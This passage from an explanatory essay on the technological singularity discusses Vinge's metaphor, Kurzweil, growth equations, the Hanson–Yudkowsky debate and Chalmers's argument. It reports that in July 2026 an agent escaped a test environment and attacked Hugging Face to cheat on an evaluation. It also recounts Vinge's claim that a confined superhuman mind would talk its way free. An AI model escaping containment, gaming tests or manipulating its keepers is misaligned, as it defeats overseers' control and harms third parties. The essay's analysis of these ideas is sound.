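| An infinite quantity | Curvature usually grows without bound as a path nears its end | Nothing becomes infinite, according to Vinge | No |
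| The breakdown of a theory | General relativity probably stops applying close to the singularity | Old models of human affairs stop working | Yes |
| A limit on what outsiders can see | No signal from inside the horizon ever reaches them | People beforehand cannot foresee what comes after | In part, because people can wait and find out |
| A point of no return | Leaving would require travel faster than light | Competition makes the process impossible to stop | In part, because no law of nature forbids stopping |
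| What someone crossing it would notice | Nothing at the horizon of a large black hole, and lethal tidal forces near the singularity | A sudden and surprising change | Not with the horizon, but roughly with the singularity |
| A definite location | The horizon is exact, though no local measurement can find it | The moment when superhuman intelligence first exists | Only if that moment is sharp |

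The comparison holds best for the breakdown of a theory, which is also the match Vinge intended. He explained in 1998 that he had taken the metaphor from general relativity to describe "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to replace it. He conceded that the word's greatest weakness was its suggestion that something goes to infinity. One critic preferred "the transcendence", which Vinge rather liked, apart from its religious overtones.

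Even here the comparison is only approximate. Physicists can calculate from general relativity where its predictions become infinite, so they know where to stop trusting it. Nobody has a comparable equation for human affairs. Von Foerster and colleagues had an equation that predicted an infinite population on a particular date, but it failed decades before then.

The original comparison with the centre is apt partly because the singularity inside a simple black hole lies ahead in time, so a traveller cannot steer around it. People would also reach a technological singularity by waiting.

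Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, explains the metaphor by quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that the laws of science and the ability to predict would break down at the singularity. A few paragraphs later, Brand describes people treating events decades away, "beyond the imagined event horizon", as unknowable. But general relativity still works at the horizon, and physicists can use it to calculate what happens to a traveller who crosses. The horizon only prevents information from getting out, so it is the wrong comparison if the metaphor is meant to show that models fail.

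A short blog post, *The event horizon is near*, argues that an event horizon suits the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version of the idea better than a singularity does, because a singularity involves something infinite and a horizon only a limit on knowledge. But that limit is permanent only for those who stay outside the horizon, and nobody can stay in 2025 while the rest of the world goes on to 2035. Everyone falls in together, so humanity is more like the astronaut than the colleagues watching from a distance.

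Brand suggests that accelerating technology might stretch a society, as tidal forces stretch a traveller falling into a black hole, until the people at the leading edge disappear from everyone else's view. Those left behind would then be outside a real horizon, though they could still cross it by catching up.

Vinge argued that there is a point of no return because advances in automation bring such economic, military or even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat. This is a reasonable political forecast, but it is less certain than the rule that nothing travels faster than light. Governments might agree on limits and enforce them, or a war might destroy the chip factories.

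### No undefined point, and a limit that moves

Templeton (2004), in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, objects that history has no undefined point like the one 1/x has at zero, because something happens in every second of it. Templeton's example is the origin of language. Humans before language could not have understood poetry, however long it was explained to them, so the change was as deep as the one Vinge described. Yet nobody can name the second when language arose. Templeton suggests the image of a blind corner, which a driver can't see around until reaching it.

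In a comment below the post, Brian Atkins answered that a fast enough change would have a date, and that people might look back on a particular 75.8 hours in 2018 as the time when everything changed. A change that fast would have a definite location in time, but it would still have no undefined point, because the hours would follow one another and someone could write a history of them. In general relativity, by contrast, the path of a traveller who reaches the singularity cannot be extended to any later time.

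Michael Lorrey raised a different objection on the mailing list where enthusiasts discussed Vinge's replies in 1998. In a message that den Otter (1998) quotes, he argued that the singularity is only the horizon of a person's view of the future. In his view, approaching it means amplifying human intelligence, and more intelligent people can see further, so the singularity is "ALWAYS in the future" and nobody will ever reach it. Den Otter answered, in a message that Legg (1998) quotes, that the arrival of superintelligence would be a real event at a fixed time.

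They were defending different definitions, and each is right about his own. But whether a limit on foresight recedes also depends on how technology grows. Suppose that people can foresee technology only as far as two doublings ahead. If growth is exponential, two doublings always take the same time, so the limit stays the same distance away, as Lorrey says. If growth instead follows the hyperbola A = 10/(10 − t), each doubling takes half of the time remaining before t = 10, so two doublings take three-quarters of it. People can then see 7.5 units ahead at time 0, 3.75 at time 5, and only 0.75 at time 9. The distance shrinks to zero as time approaches 10.

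Greater intelligence would help less than Lorrey hoped. People who could foresee ten doublings would see across 99.9 per cent of the time remaining, but not past the end of it. So, at least on this simple picture of foresight, a wall across the future requires hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth produces only an ordinary horizon, which moves back as one walks towards it. This is one place where Vinge's two claims depend on each other.

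### Kurzweil's defence of the word

In the epilogue to his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) answers the complaint that nothing in his singularity is infinite. He admits that computation, memory and intelligence will all stay finite, but argues that the same is true of black holes. In theory a physical singularity has infinite density, but he argues that quantum mechanics does not allow infinite values. He concludes that his use of the word is as justified as the physicists', because both refer to values that are unimaginably large but finite.

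Kurzweil is right that many physicists do not expect to find a real infinity inside a black hole, though the question is more open than he allows. The larger problem is that physicists use the word "singularity" where a theory gives an infinite answer, from which they infer that the theory has failed and roughly where. A very large finite number, such as the number of atoms in the Sun, does not qualify. An exponential curve is finite on every date, however far ahead, so Kurzweil's use of the word does not identify any such failure.

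Kurzweil then shifts the comparison to the event horizon around the singularity, which he says is the interesting part of a black hole. He says people find it hard to see past the horizon in history too, because future civilisation will have so much more computing power than a human brain. He puts a brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second and the civilisation of 2099 at 10⁶⁰, and asks how a brain could imagine what that civilisation will think.

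A ratio of speeds does not show whether there is a barrier to understanding. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He wrote that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years without arriving at one human insight. Someone who thought in the same way as a neighbour but a million times faster would be hard to keep up with, but the neighbour could probably still follow the reasoning afterwards from notes. If there is a barrier, it comes from the kind of thinking rather than the amount, which is all that 10⁶⁰ measures.

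Kurzweil does not think the barrier is complete. Black holes give off a faint glow called Hawking radiation, and he accepts the view that this radiation carries information about what fell in. Physicists have also learned a great deal about black holes without visiting one. He thinks people can reason about life after the singularity in the same way, and he spends much of his book doing so.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

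Chess offers a clearer example of how much a weaker mind can know about a stronger one. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Arbital points out that anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making those moves. So its programmers, who were much weaker players, could not predict its every move. They still knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it would usually succeed.

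Arbital explains how someone can be unsure of every step but confident of the result by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. Suppose a player assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The player has the same expectations of both machines' next move, but expects to lose the game to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue probably means that the player has missed something and should expect to lose sooner.

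Vinge used the same kind of reasoning when he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He asked his readers to imagine being confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He was confident that, over the years, the readers would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free, though he could not say what the advice would be. The 1993 paper contains several more predictions about what would follow the singularity, including possible human extinction, so Vinge can't have believed that nothing could be known about it.

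The chess example is limited because everyone knows what Deep Blue is trying to do, and the rules define winning. If we don't know a superhuman mind's aims, we can predict that it will achieve them and still know very little about what the world will look like. Arbital's partial answer is that some methods are useful for almost any aim. People who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could tell that it was built to move electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Finney (1998) argued more modestly on the mailing list that although people might be like ants to such minds, even ants can predict some of what humans do.

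These arguments count against the strong claim that the future is unknowable, and Vinge partly gave it up. Most people he had talked to before 1998 doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, but Hanson's commentators mostly accepted that this was possible and disputed the claim of unknowability. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no decisive counterargument, but that his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He was prepared to defend a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. He also said that if the change came slowly, it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhuman minds would be like, which assumes that such speculation isn't hopeless.

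The milder claim also suggests a more charitable reading of the horizon. Schwarzschild's time coordinate fails at the horizon of a black hole, but another coordinate continues smoothly across it. Similarly, a forecast of individual moves or inventions may fail at a point where a forecast of outcomes still works. The parallel is loose, because physicists can prove that the second coordinate remains valid at the horizon, but nobody can prove in advance that a forecast of outcomes will hold.

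### How company leaders use the word

For most of its history, the term "singularity" belonged to science fiction and futurism. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but went on to describe a change that most people would find manageable. He wrote that wonders become routine and then the minimum that people expect, and that in the most important ways the 2030s may not be wildly different, since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. In his account, the singularity "happens bit by bit", along an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve".

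Those two images conflict, because an event horizon is a boundary and a smooth exponential has none. The curve looks the same from every point along it. Altman also made dated predictions from the far side of his event horizon. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems able to find new insights, and in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an AI model on more than 370 open problems. The forecast was right, which counts against reading the event horizon as a limit on foresight.

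In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be.

In 2026 it became common for technology executives to claim that the singularity had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects the main examples. Elon Musk announced it in January. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", though they admitted that the term was fuzzy and perhaps overworked. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Others were more careful. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Against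 Moloch, *AI Radar #27*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*).

Altman's position has changed. By July 2026 he was saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. On 6 December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", in a podcast interview that Sanders (2026) describes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. A traveller falling into a black hole crosses the horizon before reaching the singularity, so being past the horizon in 2025 and on the eve of the singularity in December 2026 would fit the comparison, but already being in the singularity in July would not. The word is probably too loosely defined for the statements to conflict, and Sanders notes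 that it has no agreed measurable threshold.

The evidence behind these statements is mostly about speed. Stripe told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen by half in a year, and that the typical business among its 2026 customers was earning 50 per cent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These are large changes, but a company can grow quickly without any superhuman mind being involved. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the agent was still pursuing a task that humans had set and OpenAI could still shut it down.

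Vinge suggested some symptoms of the singularity to watch for. In 1998 he said one would be that the builders of very large systems gave up deterministic engineering for methods closer to biology, until animal terms described the most powerful systems best. That has largely happened, because companies now train AI systems on data instead of writing out their rules, and cannot predict exactly how a system will behave. He also expected the most effective research organisations to stop running short of scientists and engineers. This has only partly happened. According to Axios, in August 2026 humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

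In the December interview, Altman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He thus treats the loss of foresight that Vinge described as something for governments and companies to prevent. This implies that there is still time to prevent it, so the event horizon of 2025 cannot have been a point of no return. Altman added that the limit need not last for ever, because people will get smarter, which is more or less what Lorrey said in 1998. Like the chess player who can predict the result but not the moves, he said of the inventions to come that "the order will probably be very unpredictable, but the trend seems certain" (quoted more fully in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*).

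Vinge's singularity was an event caused by the arrival of superhuman intelligence, after which the human era would be over within a month or two, or perhaps a day or two. A gradual singularity needs no such event. Clark described the singularity to the IMF as the moment when AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace, and credited the definition to Vinge. Without superhuman minds, however, this definition is closer to the ever-accelerating progress in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. Vinge carefully distinguished that idea from his own, in which superhuman intelligence was "the essence of the Singularity".

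Speed alone does not distinguish the two versions, because Vinge thought a slow singularity was possible and hoped for it. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) ranked the possibilities as he saw them that September. He put a very hard (extremely sudden) takeoff first. His second possibility was that no singularity would happen, because people would never learn to manage complex software. He ranked "Metaman" lower. In this version, humanity and its machines gradually become a single superhuman organism, probably through a very "gentle" takeoff. A gentle takeoff is hard to date, and Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that this version had happened centuries ago.

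## How the feedback loop was spelled out, 1985 to 2013

How sudden a takeoff would be depends on how quickly one improvement leads to the next. Vinge never wrote an equation for this, but Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, had already published one in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He started from the cost of computing power, which was halving about every four years, and assumed that this pace depended on the number of computer scientists.

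If a company built a machine as capable as one of those scientists, training it would be expensive, but copying its memory into a second machine would cost very little, so there could soon be as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Solomonoff reasoned that with twice as many researchers, the cost of computing would halve every two years instead of every four. As computing got cheaper, companies could afford more artificial researchers, who would make it cheaper still.

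### More researchers

Two equations describe this loop:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = bc

Here c is the size of the research community, including machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and at R = 1 a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community. In the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money can buy machines. In the second, the proportional growth rate of x depends on the number of researchers. (The constant b is 0.173, which makes x double every four years when c is 1.) Combining the two gives

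dc/dt = b(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, with the same exponent of 2 as in the equation for world population. Solomonoff calculated that c would reach infinity after 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth therefore makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long.

Solomonoff guessed that the hardware for 10,000 human-level machines would cost $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on (R = 0.1) would put the singularity in about 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop working near that point, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

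That forecast holds only if the equations remain valid until almost the singularity. With R = 0.1, the community less than doubles in the first five years and grows to about eleven times its original size after ten. It reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the singularity, when the cost of computing would be halving every two weeks. It is hard to see how anyone could design, manufacture and install new computers at that pace.

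The model also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always halves the time they need, so they never get in one another's way or run out of easy ideas. Solomonoff worried most about the hardware. Past progress had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". On the other hand, his model adds artificial researchers without ever making them cleverer. In an afterthought, he suggested that one large machine would achieve far more than the same computing power divided among separate researchers, because its parts could share ideas completely instead of talking.

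### Faster researchers

A simpler version of the loop keeps the number of researchers fixed and speeds them up. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes an early form of it by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles every two years of work. With human researchers, two years of work take two years. If the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, the first doubling still takes two years, but afterwards they think twice as fast and finish the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and the total is

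2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

So infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The researchers in this calculation move to faster computers only at the end of each doubling. If they benefit from every small improvement at once, the total falls to about 2.9 years. Kendiukhov uses this continuous version with an initial doubling time of 18 months and gets 2.16 years.

The argument assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time, or that laboratories and factories speed up along with the researchers. It also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last.

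In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) investigated how far that second assumption could be relaxed. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and first assumed that each additional unit of knowledge multiplies V by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their own speed, that speed follows a hyperbola with a singularity.

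Moravec considered this link between knowledge and speed "surely too optimistic". It suits independent inventions. For example, if a new method halves the work of sorting a list and a new circuit runs twice as fast, using both makes sorting four times faster. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and more knowledge takes longer to search. So he tried weaker links, and was surprised that the singularity remained even when V was only the square of W. When V equaled W, growth was merely exponential.

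Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that there is a singularity if V is W raised to any fixed power above 1, though a power close to 1 puts it far in the future. Doubling the world's knowledge therefore has to more than double the rate at which knowledge grows. This is the threshold at p = 1 again, but Moravec's derivation also shows how far returns can diminish without preventing a singularity. Under his first assumption, one more unit of knowledge always multiplies computer speed by 2.7. If V is instead W to the power 1.1, a singularity still follows, even though at W = 100 another unit adds only about 1.1 per cent to computer speed.

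He also found a narrow range in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. One example is V = W(1 + log W). If W starts at 1, knowledge grows about 190 millionfold by time 3, while an exponential that starts at the same rate grows twentyfold. If the logarithm is squared, the equation has a singularity again. Whether there is a singularity can therefore depend on a detail that nobody could measure.

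Hal Finney objected on the mailing list that had discussed Vinge's ideas. He expected diminishing returns, and thought that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of their effort. Another contributor complained that such exercises ignored fifty years of economic research on growth. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that economists usually seem to choose equations that avoid explosive growth, and that some rule out infinite knowledge in a finite time on principle. He thinks this is too strict, because a model that eventually fails can still be accurate for a while. Finney's objection is harder to dismiss, because the equations give only Moravec's threshold for how strong diminishing returns would have to be to prevent explosive growth, not their actual strength.

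Past growth can't show how progress depends on the researcher's intelligence. Kendiukhov points out that while people do all the research, any rule for this dependence fits the observed growth rate if the constant is chosen to match. The rules give different forecasts only once the researchers' intelligence starts to change.

### Three schools

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for many ideas, and Sandberg counted nine. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the main ones into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

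| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will change faster than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can forecast when inventions will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about what comes after such minds |
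| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that technology has improved can improve technology further, including themselves | The feedback runs away and produces minds far beyond ours before it meets physical limits |

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argues that the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to the year 2099. If superhuman minds arrive before then, the strong event horizon claim implies that such a forecast is impossible. The strong intelligence explosion claim implies that the forecast is too slow, because those minds would design chips faster than human engineers can. These two claims also conflict with each other, since anyone who expects superhuman minds to improve themselves rapidly is predicting what they will do.

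The accelerating change school and the intelligence explosion school are easy to confuse because both rely on feedback. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that every evolutionary process, in biology or in technology, uses the products of one stage to create the next. In *What's Your Law?* (2004), he described a sequence in which evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to create more. On this account, the loop has been running since life began, and machine intelligence is only its next stage.

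Kurzweil accepted that any one technology eventually levels off, but held that another then takes over. He counted five such technologies in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expected Moore's law to end by 2019 without stopping the wider trend. In his equations, computer power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computer power, so both grow exponentially. Spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially, but the equations still have no finite-time singularity.

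Sandberg noticed that this result depends on an arbitrary choice. In Kurzweil's model, spending on computers rises with time, regardless of what the computers achieve. If better technology also made the world richer, and some of that wealth paid for more computers, the same equations would have a finite-time singularity.

Doubling times shrink much more slowly in Kurzweil's forecast than in Yudkowsky's series. On the curve Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century data, the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled in about four years in 1900 and in a little over one year in 2000. It would still take about four months to double in 2099. In Yudkowsky's series, the doubling time falls from two years to less than a day within four years.

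In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking Kurzweil why his chart followed the same trend even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered, off the cuff, that superintelligence would keep the trend going. He seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became smarter. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. A mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he found it implausible that such a mind would still take 18 months to design the next chip.

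He is right that there is no reason to expect a trend set by human engineers to continue unchanged with much faster engineers. But the opposite extrapolation, that each doubling stays equally difficult while the designers get faster, is also only a guess.

### Closing the loop

The intelligence explosion claim rests on the fact that human brains have stayed essentially the same throughout the history of technology. The people who invented the plough and those who invented the transistor all had brains of about 1,250 cubic centimetres. Farming, writing and computers each made later inventions easier, but nobody could use these gains to enlarge the brain, speed up its neurons or redesign how it thinks. Technology improved almost everything except the intelligence that produced it. If technology can now improve that intelligence too, the two will form a feedback loop.

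Critics replied that the loop was already closed, since engineers use computers to design better computers. Yudkowsky answered in a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, with the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays him $500 a year, and spends the interest. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once, to $100,500. They would grow exponentially only if he kept reinvesting the interest. Similarly, a program that speeds up other programs can speed itself up, but running it on itself again brings no further improvement.

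Yudkowsky tests whether a loop is strong by changing one part of it and seeing how much the rest responds. He guessed that a doubling would have taken 19 months instead of 18 if Intel's engineers in 2008 had been forced to use computers from 1998, and 17 months if they had received sealed computers from 2018. A reader objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could have linked many old machines together at modest cost, though he admitted he didn't know how much computing the work required.

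He then imagined the engineers themselves running as software on the chips they make. Chips from six doublings ahead would make both the engineers and their progress 64 times faster. He called this scenario unrealistic and used it only to illustrate a strong loop. The distinction is useful because it lets us ask how strong a loop is, not just whether one exists, and it allows for intermediate cases in which machines do some of the research and people do the rest.

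Several technologies could drive the loop, and they differ in how soon one improvement can help produce the next. People with brain–computer interfaces would probably use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces, but someone would have to build and implant each new generation. A mind that runs on a computer runs faster on each new chip, but has to wait for a factory to make it. An AI that rewrites its own software can benefit straight away, on the computer it already has.

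Yudkowsky expects rewritten software to matter most, because small gains compound when they come quickly. An investment that returns a tenth of a per cent an hour, reinvested for a year, grows more than 6,000-fold, far more than one that returns a hundredfold in a year. He also argues that better minds achieve more than larger or faster ones, and that extra minds of the same kind achieve least. For example, no number of chimpanzees can replace a human engineer. On this view, Solomonoff's loop uses the weakest kind of improvement, extra minds, and the series that adds up to four years also leaves out the strongest, better minds.

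### The chain reaction

In the strong claim, Yudkowsky compares the loop to nuclear fission. Each improvement in intelligence must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. The size matters because if every improvement led to 1.1 others, each only 80 per cent as large, the loop gain would be 0.88. The total improvement would then level off at about eight times the first, even though the number of improvements kept rising.

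Delayed neutrons greatly slowed the growth of the first self-sustaining artificial chain reaction. In Chicago on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod from a pile of uranium and graphite until each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times the size of the last. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Yudkowsky notes that if the factor of 1.0006 had applied to the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

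For an AI, building a chip factory is like waiting for the delayed neutrons, while rewriting code or renting more computers brings an immediate return. Yudkowsky describes what might follow for different gains:

- **Below 1:** the result is a "fizzle", in which human-level machines are possible but hardly worth building.
- **Slightly above 1:** there is "combustion", in which machines gradually speed up the growth of the whole economy.
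- **Well above 1, with immediate returns:** there is an explosion.

He offers fission as an illustration, not an argument, partly because an intelligent machine, unlike uranium, can look for ways around an obstacle. A more serious difference is that Fermi had calculated beforehand which layer of uranium would bring the pile to the threshold, and nobody can make that kind of calculation for a self-improving program.

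The argument that the feedback loop would fizzle is that many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. If 1,000 units of work give a result of log(1,000), or 6.91, adding those 6.91 units to the original 1,000 raises the result only to 6.915. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives chess as an example. Over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the ratings of chess programs rose linearly.

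How disappointing that looks depends on the scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 per cent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. So when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. The relevant measure for the feedback loop would be how much a better mind speeds up the design of its successor, which chess ratings do not measure.

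### Hanson's economy of many contributors

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with the economist Robin Hanson in more than fifty blog posts. Hanson had organised the 1998 discussion in which Vinge answered his critics. He accepted that machine intelligence could bring extraordinary growth, but doubted that one machine could produce it by improving itself.

Hanson modeled the long history of the world economy as a few periods of exponential growth. Sandberg reports that in this model, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each transition made growth more than a hundred times faster. Hanson wrote in 2008 that if another transition follows the pattern, the economy would then take between a week and a month to double.

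Hanson expected such a jump to come from copying software that could do the work of a skilled person. The gains would still come from an economy of researchers, firms and toolmakers who use one another's results. Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson the view that no single contributor is responsible for more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, though he doesn't claim that Hanson agreed with the wording. On this view, the first machine to match a human researcher would be one more researcher among many.

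Hanson also questioned the loop argument itself. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he pointed out that several causes of growth can each strengthen the next without growth accelerating. He thought Yudkowsky's model left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest economic growth models. More generally, he preferred to analyze events remote from experience with concepts that had already worked on familiar cases, because "far is just the wrong place to try new things" (quoted by Yudkowsky).

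### Yudkowsky's answer

The 2013 paper replies with an example from economics. In the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas explained why a well-known relationship between inflation and unemployment had broken down. It had held while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation, but when the bank changed its policy, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the relationship shifted. Yudkowsky argues that growth curves produced by human brains might shift in the same way once the brains change, so forecasters should look for what causes the curves.

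Yudkowsky adds that comparisons with past cases give no agreed forecast. Hanson compares machine intelligence to farming and industry, Kurzweil compares it to Moore's law, and one sceptic compares it to failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky also complains that Hanson's estimates leave out larger, faster and better-designed minds. Hanson replies that leaving something out of a formal model does not mean he thinks it is negligible.

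Yudkowsky argues that many contributors do not always outweigh one. His example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against thousands of people, who voted on their moves. Kasparov won, although his opponents had far more combined brainpower. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading their discussions during the game, and conceded that this weakened the evidence substantially.

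Yudkowsky makes a similar point about science. He thinks a large increase in the number of scientists has not noticeably sped up progress. Scientists must explain ideas in words, spend years learning what others already know, and work through slow institutions. Machines that could copy knowledge directly would avoid much of this waste. But the lack of a speedup could also mean that scientific problems are getting harder, or that each discovery has to wait for the one before it. He acknowledges that in either case, adding machines would not help much more than adding scientists does.

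He thinks the dispute comes down to "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind can spend its effort on getting more computing power, faster computers or better methods of thinking. These let it think more or better, which helps it make the next round of improvements. The return is how much thinking ability it gains for the effort it puts in, which is loop gain applied to thinking.

### The evidence from evolution

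Yudkowsky looks for evidence about these returns in human ancestry. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early apelike ancestor, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each advance in intelligence had needed ten times as much natural selection as the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He admits that the choice of species is somewhat arbitrary and that nobody has a good measure of the intelligence gained in each step.

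A more careful version of the argument uses brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose that a mutation lets it do the same work with less. If further thinking were of little use, the brain would evolve to be smaller and the body would use the energy elsewhere. Instead, our ancestors' brains kept growing, until ours were about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better organisation must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

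Yudkowsky uses a standard result from genetics to argue against the idea that much stronger selection for intelligence hid the falling returns. A mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 100,000 it takes 768 generations to do so. If the benefit is a hundred times smaller, the chance is a hundred times lower and the spread takes a hundred times longer. If the benefits of new mutations had shrunk that much, the evolution of intelligence would have almost stopped. The argument would not apply if people strongly preferred the cleverest mates, because tiny differences in ability could then have brought large rewards.

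It is harder to rule out that our ancestors benefited from something that can happen only once. Language let people build on what others had learned, which may explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. An AI that already has all of human knowledge could not gain the same advantage again. Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every such threshold, and that machines could cross others by copying skills directly or rewriting their own code. This is plausible, but he concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

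The fossils also support a weaker conclusion than a singularity. Natural selection improves brains from outside, so smarter ancestors do not make selection stronger. In Yudkowsky's argument, the mind improves itself, and does so faster as it becomes more intelligent. If intelligence rises in proportion to the total effort spent on improving it, this change makes its growth exponential instead of linear. A singularity requires intelligence to rise more than proportionally with that effort, as in Moravec's equations.

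Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as a straight line or somewhat steeper, and accepts that stronger selection could explain any extra steepness. On that reading, the loop is at Moravec's threshold or slightly above it. This is evidence against a fizzle, but a quantity growing exponentially can double every week or every century. An explosion in Yudkowsky's sense requires a short doubling time, not an infinity, and nobody knows how to convert a million years of natural selection into hours of work by a machine.

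## Philosophical arguments for and against the runaway

For more than forty years, academic philosophers mostly ignored Good's argument. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, thought this was a mistake. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he rewrote the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong.

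Chalmers defined three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than any person. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will soon follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will soon follow.
4. So there will be AI++.

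Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. Each step of his argument also allows for "defeaters", his word for anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have.

These arguments do not require anything to become infinite. Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, and noted that either could happen without the other. In Yudkowsky's example of a speed explosion, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every two years of thinking produced a machine that was 10 per cent more intelligent as well as twice as fast, intelligence would also pass every finite level in that time. Chalmers accepted that physics rules this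 out, and used "singularity" for the intelligence explosion whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite.

### The support for each premise

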